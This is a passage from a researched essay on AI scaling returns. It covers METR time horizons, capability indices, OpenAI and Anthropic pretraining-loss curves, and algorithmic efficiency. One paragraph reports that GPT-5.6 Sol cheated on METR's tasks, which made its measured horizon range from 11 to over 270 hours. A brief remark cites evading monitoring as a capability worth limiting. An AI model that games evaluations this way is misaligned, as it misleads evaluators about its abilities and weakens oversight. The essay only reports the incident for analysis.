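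Equal steps in the logarithm of the hours don't represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. The reanalysis instead estimated this relationship from the data, and it predicted held-out results better. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the table of hypothetical models, the step from 4 to 16 minutes falls entirely within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the later steps represent larger gains in ability even though each of them also multiplies the horizon by about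 four.

The horizon also depends on how human results are used. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR bases its task lengths only on the times of people who succeeded, and it compares models with the human results instead of a fixed 50 percent success rate. On a task that most professionals fail, a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time might be better than they are, but METR's measure would place the task beyond the model's horizon.

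The horizon can still be useful. For a company that would otherwise pay people by the hour, hours of work may be closer to what it wants than index points, provided its work resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results that a program can check. METR found that models do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

The index can also rise for reasons other than more compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up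 the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The index can therefore rise faster over time even if a tenfold increase in compute adds no more to it than before. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Altman's two claims about intelligence and value

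In a February 2025 post, *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year (quoted in Willison, 2025) and that the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He concluded that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

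Suppose that ten times the resources add one unit of intelligence, as the first observation implies. With every tenfold increase in spending, value per dollar halves if each unit multiplies value by 5, stays the same if it multiplies value by 10, and doubles if it multiplies value by 20. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier keeps rising. Once it passed 10, larger investments would bring more value per dollar than smaller ones, even though intelligence rose only with the logarithm of spending. Ord makes the related point that such returns would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

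The index fits Altman's first claim well, but only because of its scale. If capability is measured by time horizon instead, it grows as a power of compute, which is much faster than a logarithm. Value then needs to grow less steeply with capability to reach the same total. The relation between resources and value is the one to test, because it is the only one that stays the same on every scale.

Value is hard to measure, so revenue is often used instead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Ord cites an estimate from Epoch that training compute was growing fourfold a year. On these estimates, revenue grew more slowly than compute in 2024 and faster since, which is roughly what we would expect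 if Altman's claim is right.

But Todd's figures would look much the same without any super-exponential effect. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. Suppose two companies grow at constant rates, one starting with 90 percent of their combined revenue and growing 3.5-fold a year, the other starting with 10 percent and growing tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

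Capability may also have been rising faster. On a logarithmic scale, revenue grew about 1.8 times as fast in early 2026 as in 2024, and METR estimates that the index has risen 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. If those estimates are right, value that rises only exponentially with the index could account for most of the increase in revenue growth. Revenue might also have grown without any new training, because customers were still finding uses for models that were already good enough a year earlier. Ord's doubt about whether compute drives revenue or revenue pays for compute applies here too.

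Altman's third observation could therefore be true but is unproven. The revenue figures are evidence against a simple version of the pessimistic case, in which steady gains in test scores can justify only steady gains in spending. Todd adds that models are probably worth more than their prices, because competition from free models keeps prices down.

### Plateaus that come from the test

Returns can seem to vanish when models approach a benchmark's maximum score. If the table of hypothetical models continued for two more tenfold increases in compute, the index would again rise by 0.39 each time and the horizon would quadruple. But the benchmark score would rise from 81 to 92 percent and then to 97, gains of 11 and 5 points after earlier gains of about 20. If 5 percent of the benchmark's questions had wrong answer keys, the score would stop at around 95 percent and would not reflect further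 progress.

Tests that are too hard also hide progress. GPT-2 is much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Stitching benchmarks together helps in both cases, but less for the newest and hardest tests. Few models do well on those tests, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, and Ho's group thinks it has probably overestimated the tests' difficulty.

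METR's task suite reached its upper limit in 2026. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revisited a January forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months after the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra thought the forecast already looked much too low, but didn't treat the 12-hour estimate as exact, because the suite has few long tasks and many of the human completion times for them are guesses.

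The next measurement was even less reliable because the model cheated. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if attempts in which it cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Compared with Claude Mythos Preview's 17 hours in April, the lowest figure would suggest that progress had stalled, and the highest that the horizon had grown more than fifteenfold in a couple of months.

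METR responded with a larger set of tests, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which it described in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result may be another floor, since a count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces one, even if models are improving.

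Harder tests are also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks.

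## What do the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic show?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a chart of their models' pretraining loss over several years, and in both charts the newest models had the lowest loss. Pretraining has therefore not reached a plateau, although OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three of those years. Neither company discloses its networks' parameter counts, so the charts can't show how much of the improvement came from larger networks. The charts also include models with almost the same loss but very different abilities.

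### The slowdown reports and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, the press reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. There were similar reports about Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It is a good test of the reports because it was much larger than earlier models and OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering, so its advantage over them came largely from pretraining.

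Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index of 126 for the original GPT-4, 128 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, and 137 for GPT-4.5. Ho's group found that ten times the compute added about 0.39 to the index on its original scale, or roughly 9 points on the published one. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute and scored 11 points higher, which is about the gain expected from the extra compute. However, some of the 11 points probably came from two years of improvements in training methods, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way.

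GPT-4.5 looked weak partly because OpenAI had released the reasoning model o1 two months earlier. Reinforcement learning had raised that model's score to 142.

According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 less by public benchmarks than by its loss on OpenAI's internal code. Benchmark questions or close variants of them often appear in training data, while OpenAI keeps its internal code out of that data. OpenAI did not publish the loss at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.5 had predicted text worse than the power law forecast. Gwern had listed such a shortfall as one explanation for the 2024 reports.

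### OpenAI's curve

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of the company's code. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but wanted AI companies to agree on common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

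*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main values. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level.

| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Effective reasoning in writing, which led to o1 and its successors |
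| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Several later models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Unnamed | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Unknown abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) also does not name the model at 0.76. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model behind one of the mathematical results was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

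The loss fell by only 23 percent in total, from 0.99 to 0.76. The probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 to 47 percent. Over the same range, OpenAI's models went from holding a conversation to answering questions that its researchers had thought about for years. Ord calculated that halving the loss would take a millionfold increase in compute, but OpenAI's models made these gains without getting near a halving. Under the same 2020 law, a 23 percent fall would take about 200 times the compute.

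Lower loss doesn't explain all of the gains in ability, however. OpenAI also trained its later models heavily by reinforcement learning, and Pachocki notes that reasoning in writing doesn't reduce perplexity. He also connected the abilities with the losses after seeing what the models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, since no published model has reached it, but it will be hard to prove wrong because the abilities it predicts are unknown.

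Pachocki, like Gwern, expects small reductions in loss to bring very large gains in intelligence as loss approaches its floor. 杨 notes that nobody knows where the floor is for this code, but it must be below 0.76. That bound is enough for a rough check on GPT-4.5.

GPT-4's loss was 0.91, so its reducible loss on this code was at least 0.15. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss, or at least 0.045 here. GPT-4.5 should then have reached 0.865 or lower, but it reached 0.876. It seems to have predicted text slightly worse than forecast, but the margin is too small to be sure. The curve's exponent comes from a different kind of text, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer split the code into 1.3 percent fewer tokens, that would explain the whole shortfall of 0.011.

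The 2024 reports were probably right that the larger model was a modest improvement, but that doesn't mean size had stopped helping. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any earlier OpenAI model and scored clearly higher than GPT-4o.

### The same loss and different abilities

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of objections to using loss alone. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes, not the loss values, are comparable between companies. The table combines Epoch AI's public index with figures from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

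| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI | Public index (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. This is most likely because OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model, or a very similar one, and then trained them to reason. In that case, o1 and o3 are probably no larger than GPT-4o. Based on the slope that Ho's group measured, a 22-point gain from compute alone would require nearly 300 times as much compute.

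GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The public index puts the four models in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released over eight months, have nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

These cases show how much a developer can add to a model after pretraining. They don't contradict the finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal, since that finding concerned base models. They also aren't evidence that larger networks bring poor returns, because the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is one of pretraining with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are a better comparison for size, since OpenAI had trained neither to reason at length. GPT-4.5, the larger model,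 scored 10 points higher on AECI.

The same scores allow a rough test of whether equal drops in loss bring larger gains in capability as loss falls. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the public index rose from 119 to 126, or about 0.9 points for each 0.01 of loss. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.034 and the index rose by 11 points, or about 3.3 for each 0.01, nearly four times as much. This is consistent with Gwern's argument, but it is weak evidence because the confidence intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap widely and GPT-4.5 benefited from better training after pretraining.

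Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the improvement in open-weight reasoning models happened without lower loss. Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, the index rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. This suggests that roughly half of the progress happened without lower loss.

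Ivanov got similar results when measuring perplexity on code, on web text and on a mixture of pretraining data, which is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's choice of code. Ivanov is unsure whether the same proportions hold at the leading companies, but if they do, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A company that could no longer lower its loss would put more effort into everything else.

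Kaplan objects to such a limit because loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so the limit would push companies towards that method, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan also objects that a company could shift its figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

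### A faster fall in loss without faster gains in test scores

OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Except at GPT-4.5, it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2.

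In the METR analysis that found the sevenfold acceleration, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year, and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

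Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index has a break in its trend at that point. If loss tracked ability closely, test scores should also have started rising much faster.

OpenAI's best public score rose from 128 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 152 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or about 15 points a year, while loss barely changed. At GPT-4.5's rate of 3.3 points for each 0.01 of loss, the fall in loss from about 0.90 to 0.76 would by itself have raised the score by about 46 points within a year, compared with about 15 if the index had continued its earlier trend. This counts against the idea that capability per unit of loss keeps growing, at least as these indices measure it.

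The METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a December 5 note. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working out an answer. A model that uses them well can score much higher even if its base model has hardly changed. Models can write freely under both indices, so the indices measure the combined effect of better prediction and better use of output. According to Techkoll, the researchers think the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

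Suppose the index rises by 15 points every year (the figures here are invented). In 2025, 13 of those points come from better use of output tokens and 2 from pretraining. In 2026, 4 come from better use of output tokens and 11 from pretraining. The loss curve then bends sharply while the index continues in a straight line.

The explanation fits o1 and o3, which improved a great deal with no change in loss. But it requires one source of progress to slow down by about as much as the other speeds up, which would be quite a coincidence. METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. One could test it by making models answer without any written reasoning. If the explanation is right, their scores should have started to rise faster in early 2026, when the loss began to fall faster.

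The indices may also understate the improvement because they depend on benchmarks, many of which the newest models have nearly solved. METR's task suite reached its upper limit in the same year. The gap between loss and scores in 2026 could therefore come partly from the tests' upper limits. It is also hard to detect a change of slope with less than a year of data.

Earlier breaks in the index don't line up with OpenAI's loss either. The index's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company and finds that this acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by a similar amount, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement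 learning, which Anthropic took up later, caused both accelerations.

According to Techkoll's account of METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat, and it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. OpenAI's scores rose faster in 2024 even though its loss was flat, while Anthropic's scores did not speed up that year despite its falling loss. Loss therefore appears to have had little to do with when either company's scores accelerated.

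### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. gw considers this the default hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research and use computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for several increases in scale, some of them overlapping.

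The numbers fit this account fairly well. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 in 2026. That averages a little over 0.04 a year, only half the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sevenfold acceleration looks dramatic because METR compares a sudden drop with the stagnation before it. Part of that drop also only reversed an earlier rise, since GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

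Pachocki, by contrast, writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that many fundamental advances could come in quick succession as early as 2027. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. Progress should slow before then or soon after if OpenAI was only catching up, but the steep decline should continue if AI research assistants are speeding up improvements in pretraining.

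The measurement may also exaggerate the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase is concerned that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this. If the newer tokenizer cut code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old one. OpenAI's models would then have made progress between 2023 and 2024 that the chart doesn't show, and the later acceleration would be smaller than seven times. But this tokenizer was introduced in 2024, so it can't have caused the drop in 2026. A tokenizer could cause that drop only if OpenAI had switched again, to one that cuts code into more tokens.

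Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. A small sample affects the individual values more than the trend. Every model had to predict the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect them all, and random error is unlikely to push several new models in a row in the same direction. An unrepresentative sample would be a bigger problem. If a few kinds of program made up much of the sample, which is possible, a model that had learned those well would appear to have improved more than it had.

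OpenAI could also have put more code into its training mix. Raschka lists the share of code among the unglamorous decisions that still improve pretraining. More code in training would lower the loss on code faster than the loss on novels or medical textbooks, so the chart would overstate the general improvement. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether this happened. Ivanov's similar results for code and web text make code less likely to be a misleading measure in general, but they come from other companies' models.

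Of these explanations, catching up seems the most plausible. It doesn't require a measurement error, and it accounts for the flat years as well as the steep one. Anthropic's curve also gives it some support, because Anthropic had no comparable stall and its loss shows a weaker acceleration. AI research assistants could still have contributed, since a company can catch up faster with their help.

### The missing parameter counts

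Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Both companies plot loss against time. Loss can fall over time because of larger networks, more or better text, better algorithms or more chips, and the charts don't show how much each contributed.

Even the total improvement that OpenAI needed is uncertain, because the floor is unknown. The table shows estimates for three invented floors, calculated from the fall from about 0.90, the level of GPT-4o, to 0.76 and the exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues use. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional operations. The last column assumes that OpenAI kept its algorithms unchanged, used more compute, and divided it evenly between a larger network and more text.

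| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.90 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute | Increase in network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 58 times | 8 times |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 2,400 times | 49 times |

The same drop in loss could thus reflect a network 4 times larger or 49 times larger. If better algorithms produced most of the drop, the network might not have grown at all. Even if every point on both charts is accurate, the charts don't settle whether larger networks bring sharply diminishing returns, because the improvement could have come from better methods or from greater size.

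GPT-4.5 is the closest either company's data comes to a test of size, but it is a single model, and OpenAI has never published its parameter count. A proper test would compare the losses and scores of several networks of known size, trained on the same text with the same methods. Anthropic has said it intends to share data with OpenAI and others, but readers will learn little about the effect of size from a shared loss curve unless it comes with parameter counts and training compute.

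## How do better data, algorithms and reinforcement learning change the returns to size?

Most algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss but barely change the percentage gain from a larger network. A few, such as the Transformer, help large networks more than small ones, which raises the returns to size. Reinforcement learning adds abilities that the loss curve doesn't capture, and larger base models seem to gain more from it.

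### Efficiency as a multiplier on compute

Researchers usually express an improvement in methods as a multiplier on compute. If the old methods need 6 × 10^23 operations to reach a certain loss and the new ones need 10^23, the multiplier is 6. A model trained with the new methods lies below the old curve of loss against actual compute. Its effective compute is its actual compute times the multiplier, and plotting its loss against that figure moves it right, onto the old curve.

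The table applies a multiplier of 6 to the curve from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

| Methods | Actual compute | Effective compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.904 |
| Old | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.843 |
| New | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 1.904 |
| New | 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.854 |
| New | 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.808 |

A developer can use the new methods to lower the loss or save money. Matching the old loss takes a sixth of the compute, with a network about 2.4 times smaller trained on 2.4 times less text.

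Ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss with both the old and the new methods. That is a drop of 0.061 with the old methods but only 0.046 with the new ones, which start with less reducible loss. A compute multiplier that is the same at every scale therefore reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, but it doesn't make the curve steeper.

### How fast the multiplier has grown

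Ho's group at Epoch AI estimated from its capability index that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate includes some of the benefit of post-training.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) set out to separate the contributions of data and model design. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to far larger sets filtered by a trained classifier. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection, using at most 10^19 operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests because they couldn't compare losses across different training texts.

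At 10^19 operations, better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and better models had the same effect as 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is far below the estimate of sixfold a year for leading models.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it made large training runs possible by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory, and a test at 10^19 operations can't detect that benefit. They also suspect that filtering matters less for large networks. A small network has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one may be able to learn from poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large network would have to train on it many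 times. If they are right, better filtering narrows the gap between small and large networks and slightly lowers the returns to size.

Anthropic provided evidence about much larger models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He credited rapid progress in algorithms. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024, so most of these Claude models used at most 2.6 times as many. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some used considerably fewer than 10^26 and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

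*backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread (backslashN, 2026), reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest and strongest models to have used more. If they did, the statement is compatible with good returns to size. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations is enough to train a network with about 900 billion parameters, so the figure doesn't imply a small network either.

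Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Most of the money must therefore go to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. Some of those experiments produce the better algorithms, so a modest final training run can depend on a great deal of earlier compute.

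### Small new models against large old ones

In the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that size has become a poor guide to ability because small models now regularly beat much larger ones. She cites a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, released in April 2024, which outperformed Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters released seven months earlier. She also points out that developers can delete many of a trained network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that networks use their parameters inefficiently.

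Her example does rule out the idea that parameter count determines ability. Chinchilla had already beaten Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, but mainly by training on more text. More text isn't enough to explain her example. The small Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, but given their sizes and token counts, the corrected DeepMind formula gives losses of 2.02 for Llama and 1.93 for Falcon, so Falcon should have been better at predicting text. Better data, better methods or later training must have more than made up the difference.

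But the two models come from different years, so comparing them doesn't measure the benefit of size when methods are equal. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year and the returns to size never change. A network a tenth as large as today's best, trained on a tenth of the text, uses a hundredth of the compute. With the methods available in about two and a half years, it would match today's best, since 6^2.6 is roughly 100. New small models would therefore keep overtaking old large ones even though the returns to size had stayed the same.

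Comparing models of the same generation is fairer. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 alongside the small one, and the larger model was clearly more capable. Some small models also get their ability from a large one. DeepSeek, for example, made a series of small reasoning models by training existing networks on the output of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Hooker's evidence is a good reason not to pay for an old large model or to regulate models by size alone, but it is weak evidence that a developer using today's methods would gain little from a larger network.

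### Methods that help more at larger scale

A multiplier can also depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design they replaced, in networks of up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The Transformer's loss curve is steeper, so switching to it raised the returns to size as well as lowering the loss.

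Most later changes didn't have this effect. The researchers removed four improvements made to Transformers since 2017, including better ways of normalizing values and representing word order, and the slope of the curve hardly changed. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

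The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues account for progress between 2012 and 2023, extrapolated to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

| Change | Multiplier on compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers as developers scaled them in 2020 | 352 |
| From Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

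The switch to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data from historical models instead of experiments, estimated the Transformer's share at about 20 percent of a larger, 22,000-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues think the whole gain for a developer limited to 10^16 operations could have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

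Their analysis also shows that a measured rate of algorithmic progress can be partly a return to scale. They assume that a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters, performs as well as an ordinary Transformer trained with twice the compute, at every scale. If developers add this design to their Transformers and otherwise only enlarge their training runs, measured efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Relative to an LSTM, however, it grows by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

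The exact numbers are uncertain because going from networks of 29 million parameters to runs of 10^22 operations is a very long extrapolation, and the results are sensitive to small errors in the slopes. Few researchers have studied how best to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might shrink the gap. The experiments also did not test improvements in data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains at small scale.

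Davidson thinks that scale matters much less for the efficiency gains that companies measure from one year to the next. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train another model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, which is most of the reported gain.

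Gundlach's group and Davidson can both be right, because a company's compute grows far less in a year than the field's did in a decade. However, Davidson had no real measurements and asks companies to publish them. These measurements would show directly how much of each year's algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs.

### Why steady progress needs repeated doublings

Under a power law, each cut of a given percentage in reducible loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, concludes that steady progress requires efficiency to keep doubling. Lu distinguishes the computation that appears in the scaling law from the electricity, time and hardware needed to carry it out. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, designs that use fewer parameters per token and better software reduce these physical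 requirements without changing the law.

Suppose that a developer spends the same physical resources every year and that efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, the total compute, as a multiple of the starting amount, is

1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)

Raising this to the power −κ, where κ is the scaling exponent for compute, gives the share of reducible loss that remains. The table uses κ = 0.155, from the *Meek Models* curve.

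| Improvement in efficiency | Compute after 10 years (start = 1) | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 69% |
| Doubles every two years | 90 | 50% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 347 | 40% |
| Grows sixfold a year | 34 million | 7% |

Without improvement, the first year removes 10 percent of the remaining reducible loss and the tenth removes 1.5 percent. With sixfold growth, each later year removes about 24 percent. Lu's own illustration uses an exponent of 0.063, which makes progress slower in every row.

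The model treats all compute since the start as if it went into a single network, which isn't how developers work. The main conclusion holds without that assumption, but it requires a constant budget, and a developer can spend more instead of becoming more efficient for as long as it can raise the money. Lu shows what steady progress would require but gives no reason why the doublings must continue.

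Gundlach and colleagues believe that many efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs. If they are right, a company that stopped enlarging its runs would lose some of the improvements that were supposed to make up for the lack of growth. It might also fail to discover new ones, since a method that helps only at scale can look useless in a small experiment.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

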